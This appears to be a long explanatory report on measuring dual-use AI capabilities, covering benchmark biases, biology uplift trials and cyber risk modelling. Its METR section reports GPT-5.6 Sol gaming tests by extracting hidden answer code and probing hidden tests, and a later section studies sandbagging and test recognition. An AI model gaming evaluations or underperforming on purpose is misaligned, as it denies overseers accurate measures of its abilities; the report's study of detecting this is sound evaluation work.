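| Refusals and filters | Too low | Unanswered items cluster on sensitive topics, and a version without safeguards does better |
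| Missing tools | Too low | Different models fail at the same operation, and a suitable program fixes it |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Models do better on published items than on new, private ones of equal difficulty |
| Guessable format | Too high | Weak models score well above zero, and scores drop when the options disappear |
| Cheating | Too high | The record of the attempt contains a right answer without the work that should lead to it |

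Capability elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and it can matter more than the choice of model. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked last of the three models at finding flaws under a spending limit, but nearly matched GPT-5.4 without one. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability has to show that more effort would not have changed the result, usually by showing that the score stops rising as the budget grows.

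A model's score can depend on how its refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect average on the DNA design task excludes the samples it refused, and counting those as failures would lower the average to 0.50 at most. Excluding them could still overstate what the model can do if the refused samples were harder than the rest.

Some gaps in a model's performance come from missing knowledge rather than refusals. SecureBio's pre-release assessment of one model found strong high-level reasoning but blind spots on dual-use topics. SecureBio did not treat the blind spots as proof of safety. An expert could supply the missing knowledge, and SecureBio still considered help with sophisticated planning by experts a critical concern.

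Guessing is easy to correct for in simple cases. If a model knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60%. Models can often rule out one or two options, which makes this correction too small. The lower scores on LAB-Bench's successor, which offers no options, don't measure how much guessing helped on LAB-Bench, because the successor's tasks are also harder in other ways.

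Leaks of test items into training data are harder to measure, because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model on. WMDP's questions are public, and so are many competition puzzles. The best check is to test the model on new items matched in difficulty to the old ones, but creating them takes nearly as much work as writing a new test.

Marking can produce scores that are too high or too low. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used a program to mark models' step-by-step instructions for common laboratory work. They said that the program's accuracy needed more rigorous study, and that a marking scheme has trouble with things like the order of the steps. A plan that includes every step but swaps two of them could be useless and still earn a high mark. Having specialists mark a sample by hand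 would show how often this happens.

### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test suite had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

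| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer points out that, under the usual scoring rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, it was far ahead of both, with a horizon about 24 times longer than under the usual rule. If horizons double roughly every four months, that difference is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

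Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. That judgement is reasonable but less independent than a measurement would have been. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

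In a mapping, the best rule for scoring shortcuts depends on the step. A model that extracts the answer to a programming task has not shown that it can write the program. Marking it as a failure may still be too harsh, since it might have written the program if the shortcut had not been available. In a cyber evaluation, breaking into the scoring system may be the skill that matters. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a cyber evaluation, and an evaluator who recorded it only as a failed attempt would have missed the most important result.

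Evaluators should therefore publish the score under each rule, with the number of cheating attempts beside it. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, because many tests have tidy instructions, an artificial setting and obvious scoring. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning and observed that it discussed the evaluation environment a good deal. Recognising a test does not by itself invalidate the score, because the model may still do its best. The concern for dual-use testing is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, so that a dangerous skill goes unnoticed.

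IRT offers a partial check. A model that is trying should pass most easy items and fail most hard ones. A model that does the reverse has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of harmful requests. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on certain ones. At a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught at least 80% of the cases where a model changed its behaviour only on certain items.

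That false alarm rate is a serious limitation if sandbagging is rare. If 10 out of 200 models sandbagged selectively, the check would catch 8 of them and flag 19 honest models, so most of the flags would be wrong. Blind spots and leaked answers can also produce the same improbable pattern. A flag is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a model.

A model that underperforms evenly on everything looks like a weaker model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detect this by comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate for the same model, but a developer has no earlier estimate for a model that has just finished training. They also studied models that followed an instruction to change their behaviour on a safety test. A capable model that hid a skill on its own initiative might hide it better.

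Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is honest. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training would give the model an incentive to hide its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and said it could become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Before a release, outside testers can't tell whether a model has learned this unless they have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

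## Test whether people do better with the model

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do on its own. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not.

### How to design an uplift trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial, which illustrates most of the design choices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave 153 people eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks.

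Participants should resemble the actor in the threat scenario. Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than the average person.

The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and 76 to work without them. If participants had chosen for themselves, those who picked the models might also have been more motivated or better with computers, and the researchers could not have told whether the models or these traits made the difference. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, although small groups can still be unequal by chance.

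The control group normally has internet access, because the baseline is what the actor could do with existing tools. Providing that access without AI now takes some effort. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots, the AI summaries in search results, and email and messaging, which participants could have used to ask an expert. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. AI use in the control group makes a model look less useful than it is, but excluding those four people did not change any conclusion.

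The time limit also affects the result, because almost nobody in either group succeeds when it is short, and the control group may catch up when it is very long. Participants in this trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

Researchers should choose the endpoint, the result that counts as success, before they see any data, because a trial that measures twenty outcomes will probably show a "significant" difference in at least one of them by luck. Hong and colleagues registered their endpoint in advance as the completion of three tasks that formed a core sequence. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

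The organisers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. As in tests of models alone, they need to turn safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and leave them on to measure what an ordinary user gets. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

### What happened in the laboratory

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

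Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models look somewhat better on less demanding measures. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of those steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group.

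Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished the harder tasks, so it deserves less weight than the registered endpoint.

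For the core sequence, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw success rate was slightly lower in the group with models. The estimate is higher because the method also uses results from the other tasks, which is reasonable only if help with easy tasks carries over to hard ones. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because in their conversations with participants the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when they had to work out a design. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

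Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the model users came to think the models helped them less, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were too high, and the low success rates left the trial with much less power than planned.

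A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With success rates of 6.6% and 22%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1716) / 0.154² ≈ 77,

which is almost exactly the size of the groups in the trial. Models would therefore have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a gain of ten percentage points with the same reliability would take about 157 people per group. With 76, the trial would miss such a gain about half the time.

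These figures assume a true control rate of 6.6%, but that estimate is based on five successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. They also assume a two-sided test. A one-sided test, which checks only whether models help, lowers the required rate from 22% to about 20% and raises the chance of detecting a ten-point gain to about 62%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, but a type that is stricter when successes are rare, which reduces that advantage. They calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17.5%).

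Once a trial has results, the range of effects that fit the data is more informative than the trial's power. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about ten points worse to seven points better. Although the trial could easily have missed a ten-point gain, its result is evidence against a gain that large, at least for these novices, these models and this endpoint.

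The trial gives a much less precise estimate of the ratio of the two success rates. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. For an actor who would otherwise succeed one time in a thousand, doubling the chance of success adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but it doubles the expected number of successful attacks.

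A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how little a very small trial can detect. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done without help.

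The pilot was mainly a rehearsal for later trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task should be safe, representative of the threat scenario, objectively scored, divided into segments, and so hard that almost nobody in the control group can finish it, to leave room for a model to help. Almost nobody finished Hong and colleagues' core sequence, with or without a model. A very hard task can show whether a model helps only if a useful model would enable a good number of people to finish it.

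It is better to divide the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, because much of the evidence of benefit in the larger trial came from the 22 steps. But some of that trial's tasks opened only after a participant had completed an earlier one, so the trial could not measure whether a model would have helped on later tasks for people who got stuck early.

### Novices at a computer

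Models help novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without models on eight benchmarks. Five appeared in earlier sections: the Virology, Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests, World-Class Biology and LAB-Bench. The other three were an early version of *ABC-Bench*, Humanity's Last Exam (a general test of very hard academic questions) and a long exercise called Long-Form Virology.

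Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered the questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Comparing each person with themselves reduces the effect of differences in ability. Another 47 people with a science or engineering background and some programming experience did the computer-based tasks, each either with models or without. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

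People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. These are some of the average scores:

| Benchmark | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| *ABC-Bench*, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet and scored 22.2% and 31.0%.

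Zhang and colleagues write that novices were "4.16× more accurate" with models overall, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, with and without models. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a bit more than threefold.

Long-Form Virology was the exception. All participants received a published paper that covered the central problem, so the control group did not have to find that paper themselves. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the help a model could have given. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from using a model.

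The improvement on the question sets is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from ten people who answered about 200 questions between them. A different ten might have gained less, particularly since some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models. Only about 15 people took part in the DNA design task.

Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. Many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, people with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

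Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Deferring helps only when the model knows more than its user, and it is riskier in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste a week of work rather than lose one mark. When participants with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

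Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse, but the figure cannot support such a strong claim because it would include anyone who was never refused, or who was refused and did not mention it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for written laboratory instructions. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is again an odds ratio, so the success rate it implies for model users depends on the internet group's rate. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, about 34% of model users would. If 50% did, about 82% of model users would.

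### Why both results can be true

The same technology could triple novices' accuracy at a desk and have no measurable effect in a laboratory partly because the endpoints differ. A question set is scored on each correct answer, while the laboratory trial counted only people who completed three tasks. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 30% to 45%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 2.7% to 9.1%. That chance more than triples, but the gain is only about six percentage points, which a trial with 76 people per group would usually miss.

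People also get less from a model than it can provide. Two-fifths of the model group in the laboratory never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret them. Novices may leave out details that a test question would include, and may not recognise a bad answer.

The evidence does not show that novices would succeed if they used the models more. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at the one task with enough successes to analyse. In the UK AI Security Institute's internal laboratory studies, people who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows the effect of heavier use, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, and so may determined people who would have succeeded anyway.

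Manual skill, a more popular explanation, has some support but fits poorly with two of the results. Laboratory work requires steady hands and an eye for when something looks wrong, and YouTube's popularity suggests that participants learned these better from watching someone than from reading. However, the core task with the highest success rate was one the researchers had expected to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge, and more than half the control group managed it. The models' mistakes were also worst on a task that required a correct design before the manual work could succeed.

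Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the gap between the results. According to METR (2026), o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet having access to it did not noticeably help people in the laboratory study finish. The models' age does matter when someone cites the laboratory result as evidence about current models, which are considerably more capable.

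The studies also differ in who took part and what they had to do, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. A better test would give the same novices both a written version and a laboratory version of one task, and add a third group that had to follow a model's instructions exactly. If the third group did best, the main limit would be how people use the model. If it failed at the same steps as the others, the main limit would be the model's advice or the participants' manual skill.

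### Setting the bar before the trial

A trial can find an uplift that is statistically significant but too small to matter, or a worrying one that is not statistically significant. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) address the first problem by setting a minimum uplift in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The paper, from Amazon and outside specialists, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

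For biology, participants had to have completed at least one relevant university-level course but not a degree in the subject. They wrote plans, which they never carried out, in one of three groups:

- the first wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another;
- the second wrote a plan without the model;
- the third wrote a plan with the model from the start.

The study measured two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written with the model and plans written without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the first group's plans after revision. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chances of success without knowing which ones had involved the model.

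Under the framework, uplift is material only if both comparisons show an improvement on the same measure that is statistically significant, after correction for the number of comparisons, and at least 10% of the scale. On a scale from 0% to 100%, that is ten percentage points.

The study had 527 participants across the four domains, and only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, the plans fell short even though specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological domain, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when they retested it.

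Setting the rule in advance is an improvement, because the developer cannot look at the results and then decide that the uplift was too small to matter. Measuring the two kinds of uplift separately was also worthwhile, since they moved in opposite directions in at least one domain. But the design is flawed because the first group had four extra hours to work on its plans, and no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the "revisionist uplift" may therefore come from taking a second look rather than from using the model.

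The rule also prevents false alarms much better than it prevents missed dangers. A model has to pass both tests on both comparisons, so one that provides real uplift can easily fail at least one. A "no" means that the study did not confirm a material uplift, but a developer could easily present it as proof that there was none.

In the laboratory trial, the model group was 13.5 points ahead on the core task that most people managed. That is more than 10% of the scale, but the difference was not quite significant. Under a rule that requires significance, this result would count as no material uplift. Yet the 95% interval runs from about two points worse to 29 points better, so the data are compatible with a very large benefit. A developer who wants to rule out an uplift of ten points should have to show that the whole interval lies below ten. The trial rules out an uplift of that size for the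 core sequence, but not for this task.

The 10% figure is itself a judgement, and it does not measure how much more likely an attack becomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecast increase in risk is smaller than the uplift, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles and some outbreaks don't involve novices.

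### The trials that are missing

There appears to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models. Some newer trials cover written work, but one of them, the Beam trial, had no internet-only group. In another, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs wrote better protocols with a model than with the internet alone. Neither trial shows whether a novice with a current model could complete the work that nearly everyone failed to complete in 2025.

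GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* attributes part of the delay to long trials not fitting companies' release schedules. GovAI suggests running trials separately from releases, ideally every six months, to check whether people are still interpreting benchmark scores correctly. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, more than a shortage of money. It also recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts, although these are harder to design. The two laboratory trials above tested only novices, and people with some training may gain more from a model.

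There appears to be no published randomised cyber trial with recent models. Researchers could give two groups the same cyber range and ordinary hacking tools, and give only one group a model. This should be easier to run than a laboratory trial because a program could record how far each person got, and researchers wouldn't need harmless substitutes. The control group would also provide the baseline that results on The Last Ones still lack.

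Such a trial might also show that the user hardly matters. Someone has to carry out a model's biology advice by hand, but a model can do cyber work itself, and some models have finished The Last Ones without human help. For attacks like that, a model's score when working alone may be a reasonable guide to what an unskilled user could achieve with it, provided the user can choose a target and get the model access to it.

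## Estimate the change in damage from a cyber score

Without a randomised cyber trial, the main way to turn a test score into an estimate of damage is to ask specialists what the score would mean for attackers. SaferAI did this twice in 2025, first for a single step of one attack and then for nine complete attacks.

### One benchmark, one step

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of creating and deploying it without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the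 hardest one its AI could solve.

Five people at a two-hour workshop put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with one that could solve the hardest puzzles. The researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, three people in one group settled on 55% to 60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. The first group thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so AI this capable would help them a lot. The second thought puzzles are isolated challenges, whereas making malware involves many connected problems. More puzzle scores would not settle this, and Murray and colleagues say the field needs tests closer to real attacks instead.

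### Six steps and four factors

In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to complete attacks. They calculated the expected damage from each type of attack in a year as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the threat scenarios.
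2. Break each one into the four factors, and divide the chance of success into the phases that an attack requires.
3. Estimate each factor without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that bear on the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks mainly by examining the cost of each stage. SaferAI puts more weight on how likely each step is to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that SaferAI's approach may be easier to apply outside cyber security.

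### How SaferAI chose nine scenarios

SaferAI built each scenario from an actor, a target and a route. It classified actors using a RAND scale of "operational capacity", which runs from OC1 to OC5. The scale classifies operations, so an "OC3 actor" here means one whose most ambitious operations reach OC3. SaferAI took targets from US and British government lists of critical infrastructure. It based routes on DeepMind's attack types, but some of these, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so it worked with four cybersecurity experts to turn them into complete routes.

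| Level | Typical operation | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against a smaller company; ransomware against a large company |
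| OC4 | A leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a smaller power utility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | A top-priority unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

The researchers kept only scenarios that were common in the past, realistic and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of that last criterion, finding that AI helps in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence of how often it helps in cyber attacks generally. None of the nine covers transport or the emergency services, although both were on the original list of targets.

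### Damage without AI

For the baseline, SaferAI assumed AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark tasks it used. The paper publishes one baseline in full, for ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

These inputs are rough. The researchers got ten groups by taking an estimated 700 crews that use other criminals' ransomware and multiplying by the estimated shares that have about ten members, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. They considered 1 to 40 groups plausible. They chose 200 attempts per group after calculating 150 from the hours of work involved, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated.

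The researchers based the chance of success on 11 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. They left out a tactic if an attack could succeed without it or if they had already counted its effect elsewhere. They treated two of the 11 as certain to succeed and gave the other nine chances of 50% to 90%, which puts the chance that the whole attack succeeds at about one in 16.

They also checked whether the ransoms were plausible. By their estimates, each ten-person group would collect about $2.1 million a year. If everyone in the trade earned as much, the total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This supports the rough size of the ransom estimate, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated damage per attack.

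### Why most benchmarks failed the selection

SaferAI reviewed 24 cyber benchmarks. It wanted benchmarks that were unsaturated, credible and relevant to attacks, with tasks it could rank by difficulty and fixed scoring, so that a given result would always mean the same thing. Most failed because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model score the answers. SaferAI used only Cybench and BountyBench in its risk models.

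For the ransomware scenario, the researchers linked the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early phases of the attack to BountyBench, and later phases and damage to Cybench. Some of these links are weak. For example, they used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles might show how well an attacker can encrypt files, but they acknowledged that neither benchmark really fits negotiations.

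In SaferAI's models, 2025 AI provides the largest uplift in the phishing scenario, even though neither benchmark tests social engineering. The reasons given for that estimate, personalised emails and research on victims, may well be right. But they come from general knowledge of AI rather than from the benchmark results, so the scenario is a poor example of what a score can predict.

Real systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, mostly with the help of a language model. OpenAI's o3 had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and those ranks add up to 113. SaferAI treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would take the total past 113. But o3 had solved only two of those 14 tasks, plus three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore apply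 to a hypothetical AI that solves tasks in order of difficulty, not to o3 itself.

### What the experts did

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered only ransomware against smaller companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks from each benchmark. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts explained their reasons, discussed one another's answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then made all their estimates again. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts did not have to agree.

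Experts at the workshop gave reasons why a better score might not mean more attacks. Some thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, since one well-known operation asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought AI could save a gang a lot of time, but that the gang might limit its attacks to avoid attracting attention. The experts also disagreed about whether AI that is good at programming would be good at negotiating a ransom.

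Each expert made fifty estimates, twice, for one scenario. This took too long to repeat for the other eight, so SaferAI used simulated experts for those. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked for the same kinds of estimate. A human specialist then reviewed the results for implausible values. At least one profile may have influenced the answers, because it included an instruction to give "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities".

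### From estimates to a total

An expert's best guess is usually the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average if there is a small chance of a very high value. SaferAI therefore fitted a curve to each set of answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Because experts gave plausible limits instead of absolute ones, the researchers adjusted a and b to match each expert's stated confidence. For probabilities, they used a related curve that stays between 0 and 1. To get the overall chance of success, they multiplied the chances for the required tactics, each estimated on the assumption that the attacker had got that far.

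In an invented example, an attack has three required phases. Without AI, 20 gangs make 50 attempts each, the phases succeed 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. An expert estimates that AI able to solve a certain benchmark task would most likely raise the number of gangs to 24, with a lowest estimate of 18 and a highest of 42. The mean is (18 + 4 × 24 + 42) / 6 = 26 gangs. The expert also expects more attempts and higher success rates in two phases.

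| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 26 | × 1.3 |
| Attempts per gang | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | × 1 |
| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $46.8 million | × 2.34 |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than doubles. SaferAI divides the increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their changes. In this example, the chance of success accounts for 48% of the increase, the number of gangs for 31% and attempts for 21%.

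A simulation repeats this calculation many times with values drawn from the fitted curves, which gives a range of totals as well as an average. In each run, SaferAI takes all the values from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks that AI doubles each of three factors, and another thinks that it changes none of them. The first expert's answers multiply the total by 8 and the second's multiply it by 1, so the average multiplier is 4.5. Averaging their answers for each factor first would give 1.5³, or about 3.4, and would hide how much they disagree.

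### What the risk models found

SaferAI estimated damage for AI that matched the best results available to it in October 2025, and for a "saturated" case in which AI could solve the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks. The 2025 AI raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still in the saturated case.

No single factor was the main contributor across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, partly because the simulated experts predicted that attackers would worry about detection and run short of infrastructure. The paper's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics where AI gives the most uplift, while the main text adds Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. Neither list is a reliable guide to which tactics to defend against, because Initial Access even became less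 likely to succeed in some scenarios.

The pairs of smaller and larger targets were meant to show whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims, but they give weak evidence either way. In the ransomware pair, more groups attacked smaller companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For power utilities, more attackers moved to large targets, although the number of successful attacks rose more against small ones.

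For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' 90% range for total damage with the AI of 2025 runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The most likely value is $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline multiplies best guesses together, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

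The nine human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones, and their estimates of total risk in this scenario were sometimes more than ten times as high. The simulated answers about probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those about quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the simulated estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, the total would be about 11 times lower.

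Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated estimates are closer to the truth, and both include a few odd answers. One human expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The simulated estimates sometimes had AI helping attackers less after it had learned to solve a harder task as well as all the easier ones. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates, so they may badly underestimate the risk if the human experts are closer to the truth.

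Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. But some comparisons, including whether AI raises or lowers a risk, may be artefacts of the method.

### Why AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios

With 2025 AI, expected damage fell below the baseline in the scenarios for state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation is that AI hinders skilled attackers. The simulated experts thought it could mislead them or make their work less efficient. Small losses like these compound, so if each of the four factors fell by 10%, expected damage would fall by 34%.

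The other explanation is statistical. Some baseline estimates had a long tail of unlikely but very high values, which raised their averages. In these scenarios, the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, even though they had seen the baseline ranges. An invented estimate of the number of attackers shows the effect:

| | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
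| Without AI | 1 | 10 | 100 | 23.5 |
| With AI | 8 | 12 | 18 | 12.3 |

The most likely number of attackers rises by a fifth, but the mean falls by almost half because the estimator has become more confident. Comparing only the means would wrongly suggest that AI had reduced the number of attackers.

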